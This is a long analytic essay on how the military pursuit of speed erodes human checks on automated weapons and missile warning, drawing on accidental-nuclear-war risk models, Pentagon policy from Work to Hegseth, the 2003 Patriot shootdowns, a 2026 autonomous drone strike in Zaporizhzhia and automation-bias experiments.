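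Horowitz gives reasons to take such errors seriously. Developers would have to train the software on simulated nuclear attacks because there are too few real ones, and an adversary might find ways to deceive it. Overconfident users could accept its answer without looking for evidence against it. Users who trusted it too little could waste the time it saved, although Horowitz thinks slightly too little trust might be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

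China may test whether better technology can replace a second sensor. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that the Chinese system probably lacks dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by two different kinds of sensor. They also judge that China is likely to look to technology to reduce false alarms rather than to political or regulatory safeguards that could slow its reaction. If two independent sensors each give a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet periods, both will do so in only 1 period in 10,000, and a single sensor would need that lower rate to match them. Better software might greatly reduce a single sensor's false alarms, but it cannot provide a second observation if it reads the same sensor.

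The case for AI is stronger in missile warning than in a drone battle. Better software does not let an attacker shorten a missile's flight time, so a defender who checks faster keeps the time saved. When drone swarms fight each other, the time each side has to decide depends on how fast the other can act. As both sides get faster, D can fall as quickly as m.

### Even odds in a long crisis

The best-known published estimate comes from Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They modelled the steps from a warning to a launch and concluded that the superpowers would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning. This is because a government that acts on one sensor does not have to wait for the second, so its leaders can start deliberating earlier, though with less evidence.

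Wallace and colleagues saw evidence that both superpowers believed a serious crisis would force them to adopt launch on warning. Using NORAD's data on false alarms, they found that a lengthy crisis under this posture would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

A rough calculation shows how small risks can add up to such a high figure. In 1983 NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats, or about 21 every thirty days. If each had a 3 per cent chance of staying unresolved past the deadline, the chance of at least one doing so in that period would be about even.

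The weakest step is the one from a conference to a launch. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, although some dealt with real missile tests. They also treated retaliation as automatic if an alarm outlasted the deadline, which left out the people who would have to decide. The 1986 estimate drew on the same NORAD counts, and it is more believable as the chance that leaders would face an unresolved warning than as the chance of war. It also applies only once a crisis has begun, because Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur.

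The world came through the Cuban missile crisis, but one survival is weak evidence against a risk of one in two.

### An annual estimate and its range

No accidental nuclear war has happened, so any estimate of its annual probability has to rely on partial failures. The cryptographer Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares this to the Concorde airliner. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, but its tyres had failed far more often than those of slower aircraft, and more than 10 per cent of the Concorde failures had led to a punctured fuel tank. The fatal crash that month also began with a tyre failure that led to a punctured fuel tank.

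Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree, a diagram of the events and conditions that must combine to produce an outcome, for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They used that term for a launch in response to a false alarm, which is a form of accidental war. In the tree, something first has to resemble an attack. The alarm must then reach the level of a missile attack conference, which the president joins, and the leader must decide to launch. In calm periods, only an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference can reach that level, but in a crisis a lesser alarm can too if nobody resolves it in time. The tree also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

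They treated false alarms as random events with constant average rates, which they took from the NORAD counts for 1977 to 1983. They put the annual chance of a US–Russian crisis between zero and 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, and assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. A computer then drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the result each time.

The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to the article estimates that the average false alarm takes between 1 and 6 minutes to resolve, most likely 3.5. An American leader who acts on one sensor most likely has 20.25 minutes to decide if the apparent attack comes from intercontinental missiles, and 3.25 minutes if it comes from submarines. With these figures, the formula gives about 0.3 per cent of intercontinental missile alarms still unresolved when the decision time runs out, and about 40 per cent of submarine alarms. For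 a Russian leader who faces an apparent submarine attack, the most likely decision time is effectively zero.

Barrett and colleagues ran the model in two versions because nobody knows whether leaders would ever believe an alarm in calm times. Their estimates of the annual probability follow.

| | Leaders might launch in calm times or in a crisis | Leaders might launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
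| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if one country keeps its submarines far away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The upper end of the second range is 5,000 times the lower end. The means are well above the medians because a few draws gave very high risks. The absence of such a war does not narrow the estimates much, because by the article's test, 37 years without one would justify rejecting only a mean estimate above 8 per cent a year. Hellman estimated about 1 per cent a year by a simpler method, but that figure covers every route to a major nuclear war, so it agrees less closely with the estimate by Barrett and colleagues than it appears to.

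The leader's decision is the least certain input. Barrett and colleagues knew of no case in which a leader had faced a serious false alarm in a US–Russian crisis, so they treated every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. This means leaders in the model launch half the time on average. If the true probability were 1 per cent, the mean estimate for crises would be about fifty times smaller.

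For calm times, they relied on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and assumed that Yeltsin considered a launch and decided against it. From this single refusal, their method gives an average launch probability of one in three. Podvig questions whether the nuclear suitcase was active that day, which leaves this estimate with almost no support.

Barrett and colleagues also assumed that Russian warning and response worked much like the American system, whereas Podvig describes Soviet procedures that normally waited for nuclear explosions. The NORAD counts were thirty years old by 2013. Barrett and colleagues say their figures for crises and nuclear terrorism are probably too high, but the total could be too low because they left out some ways of failing. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to specific values.

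One of those trends is that the risk falls when leaders have more time to decide. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, submarine missiles would take as long to arrive as intercontinental ones. The median risk would fall to a third of its previous level in one version of the model and to a tenth in the other, with no change in the sensors or the number of false alarms. This result is more reliable than the annual probabilities because the unknown chance that a leader would launch multiplies the risk both before and after the move, so it largely cancels out when the two are compared.

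## Why armed forces want to act faster

Leaders with more time to decide are less likely to start a war by accident, yet armed forces spend heavily on shortening the time they and their opponents have to act. Altmann and Sauer attribute this to the advantage of speed in combat. But a force that wants speed will not necessarily drop human double-checking. It has reason to do so only if checking takes up much of the time available and the speed gained seems worth the errors a person would have caught.

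### Inside the opponent's decision cycle

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist, described combat as a contest in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. If one headquarters completes this cycle in ten minutes and its opponent takes thirty, the faster side has acted three times by the time the slower side carries out an order, and the order fits a situation that no longer exists. Officers call this "getting inside the opponent's decision cycle". The advantage depends on relative speed, so the headquarters that takes ten minutes would lose it to an opponent that takes one, and neither side can ever be sure it is fast enough.

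Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, made speed central to American planning. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) said that concentrated artillery fire had hit Ukrainian commanders within minutes of their coming on the radio. He also said that when an American aircraft met an unfamiliar enemy signal, electronic warfare specialists used to study it after the flight and produce a countermeasure some time later. New research programmes aimed to find the countermeasure while the aircraft was still in the air.

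Neither example requires removing the person who confirms a target, because the time saved comes from sensing and analysis. Even Work's plan for missiles that learn from one another included a commander. If one missile in a salvo of seven detected an unfamiliar defence, software would suggest a response and the commander would adjust the next salvo.

The incentive to drop a human check grows as the rest of the work gets faster. If a cycle consists of 28 minutes of other work and a two-minute human check, dropping the check saves 7 per cent of the time. Once machines do the other work in ten seconds, the same two-minute check causes most of the delay, and dropping it saves 92 per cent of the time.

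### Deadlines set by physics

Missile defence crews would face a deadline even if humans made every decision on the attacking side. A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. If the antenna is 20 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres, it appears about 28 kilometres away. Suppose the crew has to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, using an interceptor that flies at 900 metres per second. The crew then has about 71 seconds between detection and firing if the missile flies at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and about 20 seconds if it flies at 900 metres per second.

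A person could approve a single shot in that time. But if eight of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer needs ten seconds to check each, the last check ends after 80 seconds, nine seconds too late.

Work argued that machines should take over tasks such as air defence, because "the engagement windows are steadily shrinking". Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and does not fire at those that would hit empty ground. Work made the same argument for defence against cyberattacks, where a person cannot respond as fast as the attacking software.

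Drone swarms leave even less time. If two swarms are 200 metres apart and each fly towards the other at 50 metres per second, they meet in two seconds. Altmann and Sauer put the delay of a remote-control link at up to a few seconds and human deliberation at a few minutes. Engineers cannot remove all of the link's delay. A signal relayed by a satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and the command takes as long to return, which adds about half a second to the time the operator needs to decide.

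The swarms have two seconds only because commanders let them come within 200 metres of each other. At 20 kilometres, the same drones would take 200 seconds to meet. The crew of a ship under missile attack cannot choose how close the missiles come. But the ship's automatic defences mostly fire at objects flying towards it, so a mistaken shot often wastes only an interceptor, although it can bring down an aircraft. In a crisis, two swarms would be targeting people or valuable weapons on both sides, and a mistaken shot would look like the start of an attack.

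### Work's warning about a less scrupulous rival

Work said in December 2015 that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks at machine speed. Three months later he repeated the rule, and the NZ Herald quoted him as saying, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision". According to *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), he warned at the same event that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

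Altmann and Sauer cite this as a statement that the race for speed will inevitably lead to the delegation of lethal decisions. Work's words were more tentative, and he added that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the problem. That October, in an interview quoted in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016), he was still promising that "there will always be a man in the loop" in decisions over life and death. In another interview, with the Center for Public Integrity, Work asked at what point a human becomes "an impediment" in war at machine speed, and answered that "you've got to delegate to machines". A government can keep people in charge of killing and put machines in charge of whatever is too fast for people, but only while decisions to kill are slow enough for people to make.

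To explain why a rival might be less scrupulous, Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments distrust their own people and so "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He pointed to the Soviet Union, which had planned a fully automated network of sensors and long-range weapons. He also quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, who had said that a "fully roboticized unit" able to conduct operations independently might be possible in the near future. Horowitz argues that an autocrat's distrust may make him reluctant to hand power to machines at first, but later eager to replace soldiers who might disobey.

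This is limited evidence about Russia and even less about China. Gerasimov described something that might become possible, and did not mention removing people from decisions to fire. Work's only claim about China was that it was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. Horowitz notes that China, along with the United States, Britain and France, has publicly stated that it will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover drones. American officials therefore had to guess how far their rivals would go, and Russian and Chinese officials have to make the same guess about the United States.

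Robert Work thought that people and machines together would beat machines alone, so a country could keep its people in the loop and still win. His evidence came from chess, where two amateurs with three personal computers won a 2005 tournament against grandmasters and machines. But chess players have time to think between moves, and chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (Hurst, 2016) reports that in August 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, worried that Work was too optimistic and that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control. Army leaders answered that robots without a human in the loop would shoot civilians.

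### American policy in 2026

Official American policy is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote this under the heading "Speed Wins" in his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon), issued on 9 January 2026. Alignment usually means that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk.

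The strategy is mainly about how fast the armed forces adopt AI. Hegseth wanted them to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and ordered monthly reports on how quickly the leading projects were moving. The strategy contains no instruction to fire without human approval, and no requirement to keep such approval. One project develops AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Officials must also measure the "operational cycle-time" of the leading projects. If that measure includes the time a person spends checking a target, a shorter check will count as an improvement.

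The strategy more directly affects the checks made before a weapon reaches the troops. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

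Work had taken nearly the opposite view in 2017. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that he named operational testing as part of the solution to the unpredictable interactions of AI systems, because it showed whether machines would do what their users expected "reliably and repeatedly". Testing cannot replace an officer who doubts a particular warning, but a force without such an officer depends more on testing. Frequent updates make testing harder, because results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

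On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, it will both buy drones and robots and use them in operations, so that troops and engineers can adapt them quickly. Congress still has to pass the necessary legislation, and the target date is 1 October 2027. The Pentagon has also requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

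Hegseth presented the command as a way to adapt faster and field more machines, which is different from letting machines decide to attack. But fielding more machines can by itself leave people too little time to decide. Work had described replacing several operators per drone with one commander for a whole swarm. If each of 100 drones needs one decision a minute, that commander has 0.6 seconds per decision.

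### The incentive as a two-player game

A simple game shows when speed is worth the loss of a human check. Two rival countries each choose whether to keep human checks or skip them. A country that skips while its rival checks is faster, so it gains 3 points and the rival loses 3. If both make the same choice, neither is faster. Each country that skips also takes *a* points from both, because an accidental war harms both sides. Here, *a* is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. The units are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes matter.

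| Choices | Result for A and B | With *a* = 1 | With *a* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A skips, B checks | 3 − *a* and −3 − *a* | 2 and −4 | −1 and −7 |
| A checks, B skips | −3 − *a* and 3 − *a* | −4 and 2 | −7 and −1 |
| Both skip | −2*a* and −2*a* | −2 and −2 | −8 and −8 |

With *a* = 1, country A does better by skipping its checks, whatever B does. Skipping raises A's result from 0 to 2 if B checks, and from −4 to −2 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and end at −2, although both would have had 0 by keeping their checks. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each government correctly works out what is best for itself, so neither is being careless, but each leaves out the harm from accidents that it imposes on the other.

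With *a* = 4, skipping lowers A's result in both cases, from 0 to −1 or from −7 to −8, so both countries check. Skipping always changes a country's own result by 3 − *a*, so the countries switch from skipping to checking when *a* rises above 3.

Work's warning fits the game if defeat hurts more than victory helps, but not in this version, where the rival's choice never changes a country's best reply. Suppose being slower alone lowers a country's payoff by 5 instead of 3, while being faster alone still raises it by 3. With *a* = 4, a country does best to check if its rival checks, since 0 is better than −1, and to skip if its rival skips, since −8 is better than −9. Both countries can safely keep their checks as long as each trusts the other to do the same, but a mistaken belief that the rival has dropped its checks is enough to make both drop them.

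This difference matters for arms control. Where *a* = 4 and defeat means a loss of 5, reliable proof that the rival still checks would remove the reason to skip checks. In the original game with *a* = 1, such proof would change nothing, because skipping is the better choice even against a rival that checks. In that case, a treaty would need penalties as well as inspections.

Governments act on the harm they expect from accidents, and their estimates may be wrong. If both believe that this harm, *a*, is 1 when it is really 4, they skip expecting to end at −2 but end at −8. Horowitz thinks such misjudgements are most likely early in a technology's life, when people tend to overrate it. Horowitz sees the biggest risk when enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy an algorithm that still has serious safety problems. Cutting back on testing makes this worse, since testing is one of the few ways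 to learn how harmful accidents would be before one happens.

### Would armed forces accept the risk?

Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that people who fear dangerous automation often assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work", he writes, and a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well. He adds that modern forces test their weapons strictly, and that the American military has adopted AI more slowly because it is hard to validate. He also argues that leaders want to control escalation and keep their freedom to decide. In terms of the game, Horowitz expects governments to consider accidents very harmful and keep their checks.

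His argument about second-strike capability concerns the value of speed. A government confident of that capability gains little by reacting a few minutes sooner. If being faster or slower is worth 0.5 to it instead of 3, even an accident cost of 1 is enough to make it keep its checks. Horowitz suggests that this confidence may be one reason senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

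By the same logic, a government that fears losing its nuclear forces values speed far more. If it rates the benefit of speed at 10 and the harm from accidents at 4, it will still skip checks. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might find automation tempting, and links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers to its sense that its conventional forces are inferior.

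The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Most suggest that if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Such a system could have made leaders more patient, because they had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if they trusted that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. Automation that delays a decision until after an attack is safer in this respect than automation that speeds up the response to a warning.

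Leaders may also give up a human check deliberately to make a threat more convincing, whether or not doing so saves time. Ved Shinde, in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, recounts Horowitz's thought experiment about the Cuban missile crisis. If American ships had carried weapons that automatically fired at any vessel crossing the blockade line, the Soviet Union would have had to choose between turning back and starting a fight. The threat would work only if Moscow believed the weapons were automatic, and a malfunction could start the fight anyway.

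Horowitz's objection is weakest for conventional weapons, which are the weapons Altmann and Sauer had in mind. His point about control applies most to weapons of mass destruction, while an officer in charge of cheap drones may accept an occasional mistake. Suppose a drone unit has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do 100 units of damage. The expected damage is then 1 unit, low enough to make skipping the human check worthwhile. If one such accident in a hundred also leads to a war that does 30,000 units of damage, the expected damage rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 30,000, or 3 units, to a total of 4, which is enough to reverse the choice.

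Whether armed forces give up human double-checking for speed depends on whether the people who buy and command the drones take the risk of accidental war into account. They can easily leave it out, because such wars are rare, nobody can measure the risk, and most of the damage would fall on people outside their unit.

The 2026 strategy also weakens Horowitz's point about testing. Armed forces can want weapons that work and still field poorly tested ones if their political leaders believe that fielding them late is worse. Horowitz anticipates this conflict between armed forces that are reluctant to adopt unproven technology and governments that expect wars to be fought at machine speed. Hegseth's orders as defense secretary favor speed.

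### When travel takes longer than thinking

In many fights, a weapon takes far longer to reach its target than people take to decide to use it. An aircraft that flies 300 kilometres to its target at 900 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes. A two-minute human check before take-off lengthens the attack by a tenth, but a check made while the aircraft is on its way adds no time. The Strategic Air Command saved time in a similar way in 1980, when it ordered bomber crews to start their engines before officers had finished checking a warning of attack. A check delays an attack only if it must come before an irreversible step, such as launching a missile that cannot be recalled.

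Horowitz makes a related point about attacks on mobile missile launchers. After finding a launcher, the attacker must send its position to a weapon, and the weapon must get there. If the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the weapon takes 20 minutes to arrive, the launcher will have driven about 13 kilometres. A two-minute human check beforehand increases that to almost 15 kilometres. The attacker misses either way, so faster decisions would not help much without faster weapons or continuous tracking.

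Armed forces can cut a weapon's travel time by placing it near the target in advance. A drone circling over a road can strike a launcher within seconds of finding it, so a two-minute human check would take up nearly all of the time between detection and strike. Armed forces therefore have much less reason to skip the check in long-range attacks, where travel time already limits how fast they can strike, than where armed drones wait overhead or rival swarms operate side by side.

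A planned air strike against a building is at the slow end of this range. The building will still be there in an hour, so taking ten minutes to confirm what is inside seldom gives the enemy an advantage. If armed forces stop making that check, time pressure in combat cannot be the reason.

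## How human checks are removed or hollowed out

Altmann and Sauer's second premise is that armed forces in pursuit of speed remove the human double-check, though checks are also lost for reasons other than speed. Armed forces can remove a check entirely by letting the weapon decide, compress it by leaving a person only seconds for each decision, or hollow it out by having a person approve each attack knowing only what the machine has supplied about the target. Complete removal is the easiest to recognise, because the weapon attacks without waiting for anyone. A hollow check is harder to recognise because it looks the same on paper as a good one.

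### When the weapon decides

Removing the human check raises a weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it can do before a person corrects a fault. According to Scharre, this potential depends on how long the correction takes, the rate of fire, the power of the warhead, the kind of target, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can travel.

Suppose a weapon carries eight missiles, can fire one every ten seconds, and has a fault that makes it treat friendly vehicles as enemies. If a person has to approve each shot and sees where the first missile lands, the weapon hits one wrong target. If a person only watches and needs 30 seconds to notice the fault and intervene, it fires three missiles. If nobody can stop it, it fires all eight.

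Scharre made the same point with four weapons that attack radars. Two exist: the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals, and the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that search for radars, fire missiles at them and fly home. All four could use the same sensor and software, but the same fault would do very different amounts of damage in each.

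| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | Time in the air | Harm if the software mistakes friends for enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The crew, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target close to where the crew aimed |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong target for each Harpy, anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone with remote approval | A person, for each attack | Many hours | One wrong target before the person can stop it |
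| Drone without approval | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | A wrong target for every missile on board |

A HARM crew needs to know roughly where the radar is, so it can consider whether the radar is in the middle of a town. But someone launching a Harpy knows only that there are probably enemy radars in the area. If the first Harpy hits the wrong target, its operators can stop launching more but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

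The drone that needs no approval is the most dangerous of the four in a crisis. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to attack, because the weapon cannot come back. The drone, however, can patrol for hours before anyone has fired a shot. If it then destroys an enemy radar, the fighting starts without any person having decided to start it. Better target recognition cannot prevent this, because the software may correctly identify a radar that no one wanted to attack that day.

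Armed forces can also remove a human check in certain circumstances and keep it the rest of the time. Scharre described three rules for a drone that loses contact with its operators. Under a "fail-safe" rule, it attacks only targets that people have already approved. Under a "fail-dangerous" rule, it may also shoot back in self-defence, and under a "fail-deadly" rule, it may attack any new target that fits its instructions. Under either of the last two rules, an enemy can remove the human check by jamming the radio link, probably in the middle of a battle.

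### One fault in every copy

Identical weapons have the same faults. Suppose that 100 air-defence batteries each meet a harmless foreign aircraft on the same day. If the person in charge of each battery has a 1 per cent chance of shooting by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, they will shoot down one aircraft on average. The chance that they shoot down ten or more is below one in ten million.

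Now suppose that one program runs all the batteries, and that it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault that makes every one of them fire. The average loss is ten times smaller, at a tenth of an aircraft, but there is now one chance in a thousand that 100 aircraft are shot down on the same day. A government might be able to explain one mistaken shot to its neighbour, but a hundred at once would look like the start of a war.

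Scharre argued that people protect against this kind of failure because they differ from one another, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This somewhat exaggerates how much people differ, since soldiers with the same training may share the same bad habits.

Software that learns from examples makes shared faults harder to find. Scharre cited an experiment in which image-recognition networks classified images that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. When older weapons failed, engineers could at least work out why afterwards, according to the advocacy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). They cannot reliably predict how trained systems will behave in conditions unlike those in the training data. A commander whose weapon has hit the wrong target would therefore find it hard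 to tell whether other copies of it are about to do the same.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, killed three allied airmen in two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It can wait for an operator to approve each shot or fire automatically.

In March a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. A radio system that identifies friendly aircraft should have exposed the mistake, but it failed, as it often had in exercises. The operator, who had to approve the shot, did so, and both crew members died. An internal Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". The operator was formally a third safeguard, after the computer and the radio, but accepted the computer's classification and so added no independent evidence.

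The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent them from firing automatically. On 2 April one battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, thinking that a person would still have to approve any launch. But the battery was in automatic mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so switching it to ready caused it to fire without that approval. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

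These two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. The failure rate per opportunity was tiny, since coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past 60 Patriot batteries and may have crossed their radars millions of times. But a weapon that fires wrongly in only one encounter out of 10,000 would still produce 100 wrong shots in a million encounters.

Scharre still counted the Patriot as evidence for keeping people involved. Operators failed to prevent the first mistake, but people regained control quickly and neither incident led to a string of similar mistakes. The fault behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. A day after that shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar without killing anyone. If no one had been able to stop the Patriot, it might have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

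### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

In 2017, the removal of human checks was still largely a prediction. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian experts and officials say it chose its target without an operator. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from such a system.

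The story comes from a *New York Times* report of 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and other outlets summarised that report, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. The newspaper's sources were Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, but some of it is physical. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators recovered a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition code that they could still read. According to Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026), its developers had trained it to recognise gas tanks and to navigate by images of the terrain.

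Operators decided to attack and chose where to send the drone, but they did not approve the final target. In Scharre's comparison, it most resembles the Harpy, because it could destroy only one target and could not return. The drone never reached its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and exploded, scattering fragments. The deaths are therefore poor evidence of how well the software recognised targets, and a drone under human control might have hit the same wall.

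The case supports Altmann and Sauer's forecast better than their explanation. A gas tank does not move or shoot back, so the drone did not need to react in a fraction of a second. Jamming is a more likely reason to do without an operator, and Scharre had expected lost communications to be a main argument for fully autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer also predicted that autonomy would spread through civilian parts. Ruberry (2026) noted in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the computer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets.

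### A few seconds to decide

People can sometimes make good decisions in seconds. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a weapon towards a suspected radar in Serbia, using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer guiding the weapon steered it into an empty field. Scharre uses this incident as an example of a person acting as a fail-safe. Nine seconds were enough because the officer had a live picture of the target, recognised what it showed and could still change the weapon's course.

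The best-known allegation that a human check was cut to seconds concerns Lavender, software that Israel's army used in Gaza to search data on suspected militants and recommend targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The magazine's sources said officers mainly checked whether the person was a man. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

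*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide, as early reports claimed. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, the paper attributes the use of Lavender's output to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The 20-second figure therefore remains disputed. Even if the paper's explanation is right, the check may have been weak, because commanders who accept a lower level of confidence let more wrong names through, however long officers spend on each one.

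If the allegation is true, the pressure came mainly from the number of targets. A name on a list, unlike a warning of an incoming missile, is still useful after 20 seconds. But an officer can approve 180 names an hour at 20 seconds each, and only six at ten minutes each. If one name in ten is wrong and the officer approves them all, 18 wrong names an hour go to the next stage at the faster pace.

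Software that finds targets faster puts pressure on human checks unless armed forces add people to do the checking. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a decision-support system, to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the work that disappeared was probably searching and copying, which a machine can do well. But far fewer people now see each target and can object if something looks wrong.

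### Approving what the machine proposes

People can also give up their own judgement when they have plenty of time. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images one after another for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants could take as long as they liked to remember which symbol it had carried.

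After the participants answered, a humanlike robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could be wrong, but not that it agreed or disagreed at random. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, according to UC Merced's *Study*.

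Participants reversed their judgement 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and kept it in 98.8 per cent of cases when the robot agreed. Their initial judgements were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. They also changed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent of the disagreements. It made little difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, held online, the rate of reversed judgements was 67.3 per cent, the Houston Herald reported.

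The participants had only a fading memory to rely on and could not look again. Those who gave in to the robot had been less confident beforehand (49 on a scale of 100) than those who held firm (66). The researchers did not intend the task to imitate real military targeting. The participants also never learned whether earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Even so, they were in a similar position to an officer who receives a recommendation without the evidence behind it.

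Other experiments let people check the machine's advice against something they could see. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

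Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from an AI. They had a 25 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least experience and knowledge of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

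Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds when an AI advised them. This is weak evidence about time pressure, because the harder rounds had both a shorter time limit and a less complete view of the aircraft, and Horowitz and Kahn did not test the two separately. They considered the effect of time limits well established by earlier research and expected less time to make automation bias more likely.

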